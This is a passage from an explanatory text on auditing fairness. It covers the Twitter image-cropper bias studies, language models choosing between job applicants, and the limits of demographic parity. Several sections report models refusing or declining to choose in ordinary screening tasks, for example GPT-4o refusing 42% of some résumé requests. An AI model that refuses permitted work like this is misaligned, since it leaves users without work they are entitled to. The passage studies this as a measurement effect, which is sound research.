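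Gao and colleagues did something similar with job postings. Each of their 6,006 postings supplied four pairs, so they resampled whole postings, which changed none of their main conclusions. Miller found a much bigger effect in a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the corrected standard error was three times the simple one. The size of the correction depends on how alike the results from one source are, so a tester can't know it without calculating it. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that calculates the correction for tests of language models.

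Names and CVs need the same care as faces. Vohra and Ravikiran used five names for each combination of race and gender and twelve basic applications for each domain, so their thousands of requests reused a few names and applications. To check that no single name or application accounted for the result, they repeated the analysis, leaving out one at a time.

### Several comparisons at once

Comparing four subgroups in pairs takes six tests. If the system is neutral, the tests are independent, and each has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%. Comparing ten groups takes 45 tests, which raises the chance to about 90%.

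The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for racial bias, so each p-value had to be below 0.36%, and two of the gaps were no longer significant. Rozado used the milder Benjamini-Hochberg correction, as did Vohra and Ravikiran. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results reported as significant. Both corrections make real gaps harder to detect, so a tester who plans many comparisons needs more pairs for each. No correction is needed to show that a system is within the slack for every pair of groups, because that claim already requires all the intervals to lie inside the permitted range.

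## Worked audit of Twitter's image cropping

Several teams tested Twitter's cropper, and their results range from a slight preference for Black faces to a strong preference for white ones. Most tested the same model, so the differences come mainly from how many pairs each team used and what the photos looked like.

### How the cropper picked a person

Before 2018, Twitter's software looked for the most prominent face in a photo and centered the preview on it. It often missed faces and sometimes detected faces that weren't there. When it found none, it showed the middle of the photo. Twitter replaced this software with the saliency model, which was trained on eye-tracking records. People in such studies tend to look at faces, text, animals and areas of high contrast. The best networks for predicting where people look were too slow for millions of uploads a day, so Twitter's engineers trained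 a smaller network to imitate them, then removed the parts that used the most computing time and contributed least.

The new software had no rule about people, so when two people in a photo were too far apart to fit in the crop, it normally kept whichever one had the highest-scoring point. That point might be an eye or the number on a sports jersey.

### The complaints of September 2020

The complaints began when a Twitter user posted screenshots to show that Zoom wasn't detecting his Black colleague's head. Twitter's preview of the screenshots showed the user and left out the colleague (Gizmodo, 2020). The next day, the programmer Tony Arcieri posted tall, narrow images with Barack Obama's face at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell's at the other. Arcieri varied the positions of the faces (Höppner, 2020, *Is Twitter's image-cropping feature racist?*), and the preview showed McConnell either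 way.

Other users suggested explanations, and Arcieri tested some of them. To check whether McConnell's red tie explained the result, he swapped it for a blue one, and the preview still showed McConnell. When he inverted the colors of the whole image, the result changed. By the time PetaPixel published *Twitter's Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020), users had retweeted his first post more than 76,000 times.

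*Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) treats this as an audit that users organized themselves. Many had some technical skill, though few knew much about algorithms of this kind. Changing one feature at a time was a sensible way to look for causes, but Arcieri was still testing only one pair of faces. The photos also differed in size, with McConnell's 936 pixels high and Obama's 838. Posts in which the cropper chose the white person were probably more likely to spread, so nobody could estimate from what appeared on Twitter how often it made that choice.

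### The outside test of 92 images

Vinay Prabhu, who later led a larger audit with Birhane and Whaley, tried to measure the rate that same weekend. He posted 92 images, each pairing a Black face with a white one, using standardized portraits from the Chicago Face Database. The cropper kept the Black face in 52 and the white face in 40.

The inclusion ratio for white people is 40/52, or 0.77, so on the raw count the cropper failed the test at a slack of 0.2, but in the opposite direction from the complaints. With only 92 images, the 95% interval for the Black inclusion rate runs from about 46% to 67%, so the cropper could have been neutral or could have favored Black faces by two to one.

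Prabhu considered running a much bigger test but hesitated. He told VentureBeat (*Apparent racial bias found in Twitter photo algorithm*) that some people were already citing the "40:52 ratio" as proof that the cropper wasn't racist, and he worried that more results would encourage them. His first result couldn't support that claim, because its interval was wide enough to be compatible with a large bias and the portraits had plain white backgrounds, unlike most photos on Twitter.

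### Why Twitter's first test could have missed the gap

Twitter answered the complaints by saying that it had tested the model for bias before launch and found none. It published the method a few days later in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). The testers had compared white people with Black, Indian and Asian people, and men with women. In each trial, they joined two faces in random order, computed the saliency scores for the combined image and recorded which face contained the highest score. They ran 200 trials for each comparison.

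The design was sound, but the sample was small. With 200 trials, a split must reach 115 to 85 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the cropper chose white people over Black people 54% of the time, as the 2021 audit later found, the testers should have expected about 108 wins for white people and would have reached 115 only about one time in five. If it chose women over men 58% of the time, they should have expected 116 wins for women and would have detected the gap only about 60% of the time. If both gaps were present, the testers would have missed both about one time in three.

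Twitter needed about 300 trials to detect the larger gap with the usual 80% power, and about 1,200 to detect the smaller one. The post doesn't include the counts, and the first test's photos may have differed from those in the later audit, so the small sample can't prove that the first test missed a real gap. But its finding of no bias was weak evidence of fairness, particularly on race.

### The 2021 audit

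Yee and colleagues ran a much larger test. In November 2020, they collected 4,073 photos of people with Wikipedia pages. They dropped every combination of race and gender with fewer than 100 photos, which left 621 Black women, 1,348 Black men, 213 white women and 606 white men. The main comparisons therefore used 2,788 photos and left out almost a third of those collected.

For each of the six comparisons, they repeated the following procedure 10,000 times:

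1. Draw one photo at random from each of the two subgroups.
2. Join the photos side by side, adding black padding if one is taller.
3. Run the saliency model on the joined image and record which photo contains the highest-scoring point.

The audit used each image's top-scoring point instead of producing 10,000 finished previews. This is a reasonable substitute because that point determined where the frame went, although other rules sometimes applied. For instance, if the scores were almost symmetrical from left to right, the software cropped to the center.

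They also checked whether the layout affected the results. Joining photos vertically made a negligible difference in the examples they inspected. Scaling every photo to the same height, which removes the need for padding, gave similar results with 5,000 pairs per comparison.

The model favored women over men and, less strongly, white people over Black people. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) summarizes the differences from parity as 8% in favor of women, 4% in favor of white people, 7% in favor of white women over Black women, and 2% in favor of white men over Black men. The graph in the audit itself shows a 63.5% chance of the model choosing a white woman over a Black man.

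### Applying the ratio test

Yee and colleagues reported their results as distances from 50%, which convert easily to ratios. If the algorithm picks the woman in 58% of pairs of a woman and a man, it picks the man in 42%, and the inclusion ratio for men is 42/58, or 0.72.

| Comparison | Rate for the favored group | Inclusion ratio for the other group | Extra losses per 1,000 pairs | Slack of 0.2 | Slack of 0.1 |
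|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women over men | 58% | 0.72 | 80 | fails | fails |
| White over Black people | 54% | 0.85 | 40 | passes | fails |
| White women over Black women | 57% | 0.75 | 70 | fails | fails |
| White men over Black men | 52% | 0.92 | 20 | passes | passes |
| White women over Black men | 63.5% | 0.57 | 135 | fails | fails |

Three of the five comparisons fail at a slack of 0.2. The race comparison passes overall but fails among women, so a tester who looked only at race would have missed that failure. The worst ratio is between white women and a group that differs from them in both race and gender, because the model selects white people and women more often.

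A slack of 0.2 is also generous for an image cropper. At 0.1, only the comparison between white and Black men passes, and at 0.05, none of the comparisons do.

These verdicts depend on reading the percentages correctly. A reader could easily take an "8% difference" to mean the gap between the two rates, 54% against 46%. Engadget, for example, reported "an 8 percent difference in favor of women" without saying what the difference was from. If the 8% were the gap between the rates, the ratio would be 0.85 and the comparison would pass. Read the same way, the 7% figure for white women over Black women would give a ratio of 0.87, which would also pass, leaving only one of the three failures.

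This reading is wrong because Twitter's post defines parity as a 50% chance for each image, so 8% from parity means 58%. The caption to the audit's main graph also defines the labels as distances from 50%, and its example for white women and Black men, 63.5%, is 13.5 points above an even split. The gaps between the rates are therefore twice the published numbers, at 16, 8, 14, 4 and 27 percentage points.

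### How far the results extend beyond the celebrity photos

Within the collection of celebrity photos, the audit's one-point margin of error is small enough to tell whether each comparison passes or fails at a slack of 0.2. Even the smallest gap, with white men chosen over Black men 52% of the time, is distinguishable from an even split.

The earlier formula for reused photos gives wider margins for people outside the collection: about 4.5 points for white women against Black women, 2.8 points for white men against Black men, and 4.2 points for white women against Black men.

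With these margins, the rate for white women over Black men lies between about 59% and 68%, entirely above the 55.6% limit, so the cropper clearly fails. The rate for white women over Black women lies between about 52% and 62%, which is evidence of a real preference, but the true rate could be above or below the limit. The rate for white men over Black men lies between about 49% and 55%. The audit therefore can't show that the cropper favored white men in general, but any such preference was within a slack of 0.2.

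Even these wider margins treat the celebrities as a random sample of the people in Twitter's photos, and a margin of error can't account for the ways the two groups differ. The celebrities were mostly from the United States and other Western countries, and a publicity portrait may be lit and framed quite differently from a snapshot of two friends.

### Contrast as a possible cause

In one variant of the audit, Yee and colleagues ran the model on each photo separately and compared the highest scores, instead of joining the photos first. The preference for women hardly changed, but the model now favored Black men over white men, and its preference for white women over Black women shrank.

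The joined version is closer to real use, because the cropper always scored a whole image at once. But a joined image has two backgrounds and two sources of light, while a real photo of two people usually has one of each, so neither version measures exactly what happened to ordinary photos.

Yee and colleagues suggest that the model gave higher scores to areas of high contrast. The mostly dark backgrounds would have increased contrast for lighter skin. The highest-scoring point was sometimes on a person's eye, and dark eyes contrast more with light skin. Women's faces may also have more internal contrast than men's, partly because of make-up. This is consistent with the scores, as women's photos had higher maximum scores than men's but not higher median scores.

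Two smaller results point the same way. In Prabhu's 92 images, which had white backgrounds, the cropper chose Black faces slightly more often. In a small extra test, the model chose Asian people over white people about 60% of the time, with a margin of error of four percentage points. The two groups had similar skin tones, but the Asian people generally had darker eyes.

Yee and colleagues call these explanations suggestive, not conclusive. Some top points fell on logos or lettering, so a group could have won more often because of what its members were wearing or standing in front of. They also didn't examine whether the people in the eye-tracking studies looked more at some groups than at others. If so, the model would have learned that preference from them. They add that contrast, even if it is the cause, wouldn't excuse the result, since a person cropped out because of a dark background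 is still cropped out.

### The bias bounty

By the summer of 2021, Twitter had stopped cropping most photos this way, but it had published the model, so outsiders could keep testing it. In August it held a competition with cash prizes for finding harms its own researchers had missed.

Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won the first prize of $3,500. He used another AI model to generate realistic faces with different features and compared their saliency scores. According to The Next Web (2021), the model gave higher scores to faces that looked slim, young and stereotypically feminine, with smooth skin of a light or warm color. The audit had no labels for age, weight or skin texture, so it couldn't have detected most of these preferences however many pairs it used.

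Another entry, *twitter crop bias*, stacked about 50,000 random pairs of Twitter's own emoji and found that the lighter the skin tone, the more often the model chose the emoji. The lightest had a probability of being chosen "+17%" above the expected baseline. Like Twitter's 8%, this figure is ambiguous. If it means 17 percentage points above 50%, the ratio is 0.49, and if it means 17% more than 50%, the ratio is 0.71. Both ratios fail the test at a slack of 0.2. Camera exposure and make-up can't explain a preference among emoji, although contrast still could.

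### A larger gap in studio portraits

Prabhu and colleagues returned to the Chicago portraits and copied the format of Arcieri's image, with one face at the top, one at the bottom and a white panel between them. They made 500 images for each of the six comparisons and ran them through Twitter's, Google's and Apple's croppers. The table shows how often each cropper kept the white person in the three comparisons for which Yee and colleagues' figures appear above. The Google column leaves out images where the crop landed on the white panel.

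| Pair | Twitter, celebrity photos | Twitter, studio portraits | Google, studio portraits | Apple, studio portraits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White woman and Black woman | 57% | 82% | 46% | 21% |
| White man and Black man | 52% | 59% | 33% | 27% |
| White woman and Black man | 63.5% | 90% | 25% | 22% |

Twitter's cropper favored the same groups as before, but by much more. It chose White women over Black women 409 times to 91 (a ratio of 0.22) and over Black men 448 times to 52 (0.12). The portraits' uniformity may partly explain this, since argmax selection enlarges a small lead most when the two people in a pair are otherwise alike.

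This result also weakens the simplest contrast explanation, that the croppers chose light-skinned faces only because they stood out against dark backgrounds. If that were true, a white panel should have led the croppers to choose Black faces more often, as it seemed to in the 92 images. The result from those images may have been chance, or the two results may differ because of some other detail of the format, to which these croppers are very sensitive.

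The Chicago collection has only about 95 people in each of these subgroups, so its results have a margin of error of roughly 8 points when applied to people in general. The preferences for white women are far outside that margin. The 59% preference for white men over Black men is only just outside it, so it adds little evidence to the 52% from the celebrity photos.

Google's and Apple's croppers mostly favored Black people over white people, the reverse of Twitter's. In each mixed-race comparison, Apple's kept the Black person 73% to 79% of the time, so it also failed demographic parity, with white people as the disadvantaged group. For Arcieri's original image, Google's cropper would have chosen Obama, while Apple's most salient point would have fallen on McConnell's tie. Saliency cropping doesn't inherently favor white faces, so auditors have to test each model separately for the direction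 of any bias.

### Crops that missed the face

Users had also complained that previews of women showed their bodies instead of their faces. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photos of women and 100 of men, using photos tall enough that they probably showed the whole body. At most three crops in each group missed the head, and those landed on things such as jersey numbers. Prabhu and colleagues used 336 red-carpet photos of women standing in front of walls of logos, and Twitter's cropper focused on the body in 138 (41%) of them. The share ranged from 19% to 79% across photo albums.

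The two findings are compatible. In both tests, the cropper seems to have followed lettering and logos, and the red-carpet photos had many of these, often at chest or waist height. Google's cropper cut off part of the face in only three of the same 336 photos, and Apple's in none. Demographic parity doesn't apply to this complaint, because each photo shows only one woman, so the cropper isn't choosing between people.

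### Measuring skin color directly

*Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) replaces racial categories with a measurement of each person's skin color in the photo, from light to dark and from red to yellow. The test divided 739 people from the Chicago collection and its Indian extension into ten groups by ethnicity and gender. These groups make 45 pairings, each with 500 images, for a total of 22,500. The images kept their original proportions because resizing the faces had affected the cropper's choices.

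The audit treats each choice as a game between two faces and gives each face an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. A face gains points when the cropper keeps it, and gains more when the other face is highly rated. The difference between two faces' ratings predicts the chance that the cropper will keep one over the other.

On average, the ratings implied that a person with light skin had a 60.7% chance of being chosen over one with dark skin, and a person with reddish skin had a 58.3% chance over one with yellowish skin. If we treat these chances as inclusion rates, the ratios between groups are 0.65 and 0.72, and both fail demographic parity at a slack of 0.2. People with light, reddish skin did best and people with dark, yellowish skin did worst. People with light, yellowish skin and people with dark, reddish skin did about equally well, so a comparison of only those two groups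 would have passed even though the cropper responded to both tone and hue.

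## Worked audit of language models choosing between applicants

Rozado ran the name-swap test on 22 language models. Each model received ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions, with two different CVs for every job, and had to choose the better candidate. Thirteen language models had written the 700 CVs and the job descriptions. Of the 30,800 requests, 30,690 produced a usable choice.

### The result for men and women

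The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the man 43.1%. The inclusion ratio for men is 43.1/56.9, or 0.76, which fails the parity test at a slack of 0.2. Men lost 69 more of every 1,000 choices than they would have with an even split. On net, the name therefore decided about 14% of the pairs, twice the 6.9-point excess over 50%.

The failure isn't due to chance. Rozado gives the odds of choosing the woman as 1.32, with a 95% interval from 1.29 to 1.35. The inverse, the ratio of men chosen to women chosen, is between 0.74 and 0.78, below the 0.8 line. Like the narrow margin for Twitter's celebrity photos, this interval is more reliable for the study's 700 job descriptions than for job applications in general.

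All 22 models favored women by a statistically significant margin, though the test used somewhat overstates the significance. It treats the women's share and the men's share as two separate samples, when each is 100% minus the other. This inflates the overall test statistic from about 24 to 34. The overall result is significant either way, but the difference could matter for a model that chose women only 52% of the time. The name-swap design partly offsets this by reducing noise.

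The models also chose women more often than men in all 70 professions, although the gap for carpenters wasn't significant. The share of women chosen tended to be higher in professions that employ more women (a correlation of 0.48). A uniform preference for women wouldn't produce that pattern, so stereotypes about who does which job may also affect the choices.

### Other cues and the order of the CVs

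Rozado repeated the experiment with other cues. The ratio test is meant for groups of people, but the same calculation shows how strongly each cue affected the choice.

| Difference between the two applicants | Chosen more often | Rate | Ratio | Slack of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man's or woman's name | Woman | 56.9% | 0.76 | fails |
| Name plus a stated gender | Woman | 58.9% | 0.70 | fails |
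| "Candidate A" or "Candidate B" instead of a name | Candidate A | 52.3% | 0.91 | passes |
| Pronouns after the name, or none | Pronouns | 53.0% | 0.89 | passes |
| Place in the prompt | First-listed | 63.5% | 0.57 | fails |

The lead for Candidate A reflects the label, not gender, as the run with alternated labels showed.

The order of the CVs had the largest effect. Of the 22 models, 21 significantly favored the first applicant, and one, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, favored the second. Rozado paired the CVs at random, so although the first CV might be better in a single pair, the first ones were no better on average over thousands of pairs.

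The order of the CVs moved the choices about twice as far from 50% as the name did. If the two effects add up, the models would choose a woman listed first about 70% of the time and a woman listed second about 43%. A recruiter who always pasted the man's CV first would get a gap about as large as Rozado's, but in favor of men.

### Why separate ratings show a smaller gap

Rozado also asked the models to rate each CV on its own from 1 to 10. Women's CVs were rated only 0.09 standard deviations higher than men's, and no individual model showed a significant gap after correction for multiple tests.

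Rounding explains part of the difference. Two similar CVs often get the same whole-number rating, which hides a slight preference, while a forced choice must pick one of them. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) measured this effect with answers to questions instead of job applicants. GPT-5 could score each answer from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so about two-thirds of the pairs tied. When GPT-5 directly compared the answers in 3,662 tied pairs where one answer was better, it picked a winner in 97.9% of the pairs and the better answer in 78.5%.

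Argmax selection also enlarges small leads, but probably not enough to explain Rozado's result. The 0.09 seems to be relative to the spread of differences between two copies of the same CV. If so, and if ratings followed a smooth curve, the woman's copy would beat the man's about 54% of the time. Real differences between two CVs would pull that figure toward 50%. The models chose women 56.9% of the time, so either rounding hid much of the preference or comparing two people changes how the models judge them.

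*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. It tested ten openly available models on the same material in both formats. For example, a school needs a math teacher, and the model either says whether to hire Mary or picks between Mary and James. In scenarios where being chosen was an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no gender gap when it considered people separately, but it chose the woman about 89% of the time when it compared them. The two formats gave similar results when the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer. Rozado's CVs were detailed, but they were so closely matched that the details may often not have settled the choice.

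Asking for a decision can widen the gap even when there is only one applicant. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, on single applications. The advantage for women was much larger when the models were asked whether to hire the applicant than when they were asked to rate how qualified the applicant seemed on a ten-point scale. Yet most of the same models proposed lower pay for women, so the direction of the gap also depended on the question.

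### What newer models do

Rozado's 22 models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) tested 20 models, including some from mid-2025 such as Claude Sonnet 4, on a wider range of choices. For 12 desirable outcomes, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place, the models chose the woman in 56.4% of 23,983 decisions, a ratio of 0.77. These profiles stated each person's gender. When only the name indicated gender, the rate fell to 54.1% and the ratio rose to 0.85, a ratio that passes at a slack of 0.2.

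The preference for women disappeared when being chosen was bad, as in a layoff or an eviction. In those cases the models picked the man 51.3% of the time, a female-to-male ratio of 0.95. A tester who checked only layoffs would have missed the gap in promotions. The differences between ethnic groups were very small, and they vanished when the profiles didn't state ethnicity. For desirable outcomes, the models still picked the first-listed person 57.2% of the time.

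Some later models come closer to parity on desirable outcomes. In the tests by Marcuzzi and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B chose the woman about 55% of the time and Qwen3.6-35B about 52%, for ratios of 0.81 and 0.94. But when asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to have made a toxic statement, Qwen3.6-35B named the man about 94% of the time.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested even newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They made 36 comparisons by race and gender across hiring, lending and medical triage, and none remained significant after correction. When the models ranked four applicants, being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions. This was about twice the largest demographic difference they measured, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that order mattered more. The models could always declare a tie, so the audit doesn't show whether they would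 still favor women if they had to choose one of two applicants.

### Why single applications and pairs need separate scales

Gao and colleagues showed 14 models one applicant at a time and asked whether to call each one back. OpenAI's models went from favoring white applicants in 2023 to favoring Black applicants in 2024 to showing no significant race gap in 2026. The audit doesn't show the same sequence across the industry, because it included only one model from 2023, and three of the four models from 2026 still favored Black applicants.

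The table compares two ratios calculated from the published counts. The first is the lower callback rate divided by the higher. The second uses only the pairs in which the model called back one applicant and rejected the other.

| Model | Favored group | Gap in callback rates | Ratio of callback rates | Ratio among split decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | white | 2.12 points | 0.98 | 0.46 |
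| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | Black | 0.61 points | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (2026) | Black | 1.04 points | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | neither | 0.14 points | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | Black | 0.67 points | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | Black | 1.60 points | 0.98 | 0.57 |

Every model easily passes the ordinary four-fifths test, but this is weak evidence of how it would choose if it had to pick one of two applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs. If a coin toss settled those pairs, white applicants would win 51% overall, for a ratio of 0.96. If the model favored white applicants at the same rate in those pairs as in the pairs where its answers differed, they would win 68% overall, for a ratio of 0.46. The callback data are consistent with either result.

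An applicant's name can change a separate decision only if the applicant is close to the cutoff, but it can change a forced choice if the two applicants are close to each other, however strong or weak they both are. A callback gap of 2 points and an inclusion rate of 52% therefore don't measure the same preference.

Scores are no easier to convert into choices. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five models score 60 Japanese-format résumés under men's and women's names. Women scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, and the gap was significant for every model except Llama 3.3 70B. This gap is 0.22 standard deviations of the score difference between two copies of one résumé. If the scores followed a smooth curve and an employer always took the higher-scoring copy, the employer would choose the woman's about 59% of the time, which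 fails the parity test at a slack of 0.2. With whole-number scores, many pairs would tie, and the result would depend on how the employer broke the ties.

Two ratios can also be nearly equal for unrelated reasons. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) scored about 10,000 real applications after removing the names. GPT-4o scored 59% of Native American applicants and 77% of Asian applicants at or above its median, a ratio of 0.77. Rozado's ratio for men was 0.76, but only the names could have caused that gap, and this study had removed them. The gap among real applicants could reflect qualifications, biased reading of the résumés or both. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and they were comparing GPT-4o with the company's own product, which had a ratio of 0.96.

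### Forced choices in triage and transplants

In two medical scenarios in Rozado's follow-up study, models chose which patient to treat first or which should receive the only available organ. These were the only two of the 12 desirable outcomes without a significant gender gap. Each scenario had about 2,000 choices, so a gap large enough to fail demographic parity at a slack of 0.2 would very likely have been detected, although those choices involved only 50 pairs of patients.

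A name may matter less in medical reports because they describe how urgently each patient needs care. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025) gives some support for this. It had GPT, Claude and Gemini models choose one recipient for each of 20 kidneys. With full medical information, the gender mix of the recipients was fairly close to that of the candidates. Without information about medical viability, GPT and Claude chose disproportionately many women, and Gemini chose disproportionately many men. If each model chose once per kidney, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, so the direction for any one model could be due to chance.

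Scoring people separately can produce a gap in medicine too. In *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025), an audit of emergency triage, GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average urgency level of 2.38 and white men 3.05, where a lower number means faster care. Such gaps consistently shrank when the models were asked to reason before answering. But Marcuzzi and colleagues found that reasoning usually widened the gap in forced comparisons, so a tester can't assume that a reasoning model will be fairer.

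People often hesitate over these decisions, and requiring them to name one person hides this. According to *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), indecision and disagreement are widespread even in carefully controlled kidney allocation dilemmas.

### Ties, refusals and behavior in use

Some recent résumé audits let the model answer without choosing an applicant. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) prompts the model to declare a tie if the candidates are equally suitable, while *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) accepts "ABSTAIN" as an answer. A tie is a judgment that the applicants are equal, whereas an abstention is a refusal to judge.

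Allowing ties can completely change an audit's result. Chen and Xiao found a ratio of 0.39 when their models had to choose one applicant, but the models mostly called ties when they could. When the models scored the same kinds of résumés separately, the difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

A model that calls two applicants tied may be overlooking a real difference, though, so a tie doesn't prove neutrality. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) describes a test in which models compared two answers to a question, one of which lacked a necessary step in its reasoning. Human judges called 9% of these pairs ties. Under fairly strict debiasing, Claude called 42% of them ties, and people agreed with only about one in eight of those.

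Refusals can also depend on small details of the prompt. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced the applicants' names with a placeholder, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests. They left GPT-4o out of that comparison because the résumés it did score might not have been typical.

Models may also behave differently when the comparison is obvious. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people requesting aid. When the requests were identical except for names that signaled race, the median model always gave everyone the same amount. When the people also described different circumstances, it did so only 2% of the time, and the average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. Some of that increase may be noise, because the figures count the size of each model's gap regardless of which group it favored, and varied requests lead to less even splits.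 Still, equal treatment of identical requests was a poor predictor of how the models treated different ones.

Lukk attributes the equal splits to something specific about race and gender because requests that differed only in the cause of the person's need rarely produced them. But the cause of need is relevant to aid, so models had a reason to treat those requests differently. Vohra and Ravikiran also found ties between applicants who differed only in a hobby, which counts against Lukk's explanation.

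None of these audits studied recruiters using a model to fill real vacancies. Rozado's result is most relevant when a recruiter requires the model to pick one of two closely matched CVs, such as those of two finalists. It is less relevant when one applicant is clearly better, and may not apply if the model can decline to choose.

The demographic parity ratio can depend heavily on what happens when a model declines to choose. Marcuzzi and colleagues report that, in scenarios where being chosen was an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B had a ratio of 0.13 when forced to choose. When it could answer "Prefer not to answer", it did so 92% of the time, and its remaining choices split about 66 to 34. If a recruiter tossed a coin whenever the model declined, the overall ratio would be 0.95. If the recruiter asked again and insisted on a name, the ratio could fall back toward 0.13.

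## What a passed test does not show

Suppose a model makes 10,000 choices between applicants from two groups and picks the applicant from each group 5,000 times. Its owner can fairly say that the model has no large overall preference between those groups in pairs like the ones tested. But demographic parity compares only totals, so the model could still treat particular people badly.

### Choosing the wrong members of a group

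Dwork and colleagues give three examples in which parity holds but the outcome is "blatantly unfair" to individuals. In one, which they call a self-fulfilling prophecy, someone deliberately selects unqualified members of a group so that their failures will seem to justify rejecting the group later. A milder version apparently occurs in hiring, where some firms under audit interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones.

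Hardt and colleagues made a similar complaint about lending, and de Raaij (2026) gives an extreme version in *Fairness in Machine Learning*. A classifier judges everyone in one group correctly and everyone in the other wrongly, but it satisfies parity because half of each group is qualified. A forced chooser can't reproduce this exactly, because whenever it rejects the wrong person it also chooses the wrong one. But it can produce a similar imbalance without ever choosing a weaker applicant over a stronger one.

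Suppose half the applicants in each group are strong and half are weak, and a model handles 400 cross-group pairs.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Applicant chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Strong a, weak b | 100 | a |
| Weak a, strong b | 100 | b |
| Both strong | 100 | a |
| Both weak | 100 | b |

Each group wins 200 times, so the inclusion ratio is 1. The model also passes the pairwise version of equalized odds, since it picks the stronger applicant whenever there is one. But all 200 winners from group a are strong, while half the winners from group b are weak. An employer who later compared the winners' work would conclude that group b was less able, although the two groups started out equal.

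A test on matched pairs could miss this too. If the tester pools the 200 pairs in which both applicants are equally good, each group wins 100. The tester has to calculate the ratio separately at each level of ability, as conditional parity requires, to see that group a wins every pair of strong applicants and group b wins every pair of weak ones.

A model can pass the test while choosing mostly less talented people from one group, even if no one intends it. In another example from Dwork and colleagues, one group steers its most talented students toward engineering and its less talented students toward finance, while the other group does the reverse. An employer who doesn't know this looks for people who studied finance. Suppose half of each group studied each subject, and a model always chooses finance over engineering and otherwise chooses at random. Over 400 random pairs, it chooses about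 200 people from each group. But only about 50 of those from the first group are talented, compared with about 150 from the second. The employer loses good candidates by ignoring group membership, which people often recommend as the fair approach.

Foulds and Pan reply that no single definition of fairness can detect all bad behavior. They expect most people who adopt parity to act in good faith, and they want an analyst, ideally working with representatives of those affected, to look beyond the fairness score at what the system does. This is a good answer to deliberate abuse, but it is less reassuring about the finance example, where the employer acts in good faith and would not suspect a problem without knowing about the two groups' habits.

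A system can also pass because it barely evaluates anyone. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality". His audit had 13 versions of commercial chatbots rate CVs from 1 to 100. For both a finance job and a human resources job, Grok 3's average rating was the same whether the CV had no name or a name suggesting any of six combinations of race and gender. But when he submitted CVs from different occupations for the human resources job, Grok gave 92 to a human resources manager, 92 to a call center manager and 89 to a finance manager. GPT-4o gave them 83, 61 and 24. A tester should therefore include some pairs in which one applicant is plainly unsuitable, to check that the system chooses the other.

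### Why a fixed rule treats similar people in opposite ways

Individual fairness requires something close to a coin toss between two very similar people. In general, if the distance between them is d, the favored person's chance can be at most

(1 + d) / 2

A fixed rule always picks the same person from a given pair, so one person's chance of being chosen is 1 and the other's is 0. Individual fairness allows this only when the distance d between the two people is 1, the most the measure permits. This holds whether the rule favors the higher score, the brighter photo or the name that comes first in the alphabet.

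Any rule that merit can influence has a point where its choice switches, unless the rule includes some randomness, as a lottery does. If an applicant loses to a rival and then improves the application one word at a time until it wins, at some point a single word raises the applicant's chance of winning from 0 to 1.

Foulds and Pan point out that parity gives individuals a weak guarantee. Before anything else is known about them, people from different groups have similar chances. In a forced choice between two people, each has an even chance if all we know is that they come from different groups. But even under exact parity, a cropper that tends to cut out low-contrast faces may leave a man with such a face out of nearly every photo he appears in.

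Individual fairness is hardest to apply when comparing two people from different groups. Dwork and colleagues think machine learning could help measure the distance between people in the same group, but they think comparing people from different groups may take human insight. De Raaij mentions asking random people how similar two individuals seem and learning a measure from their answers, though such a measure could reflect the respondents' prejudices.

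Another version, envy-freeness, needs no measure of distance between people. It requires that nobody would prefer someone else's chances to their own. If two people both want the only place, each must have exactly a 50% chance, however unequal their claims, so envy-freeness is too strict for most hiring decisions.

The objection is easiest to apply when the tester has made two applications identical except for the names. If names are irrelevant to the job, the distance between the applicants is zero and each should have a 50% chance. The tester can run the same pair many times, in both orders, and see whether the model always picks the same person. A model could reach overall parity by always choosing the woman in half the pairs and the man in the other half, and this check would reveal that.

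### Subgroups that a passing ratio can hide

Dwork and colleagues' third example shows that parity between two groups doesn't guarantee parity for smaller groups within them. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population divided evenly by race and gender, and a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. It accepts half of each gender and half of each race, but rejects every Black woman.

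The next table adapts this to forced choices, with equal numbers of each kind of pair. One system has a milder version of the same crossed preferences, and the other penalizes only Black women. The percentages show how often each system chooses the person named first.

| Pair | Crossed preferences | Penalty for Black women only |
|---|---|---|
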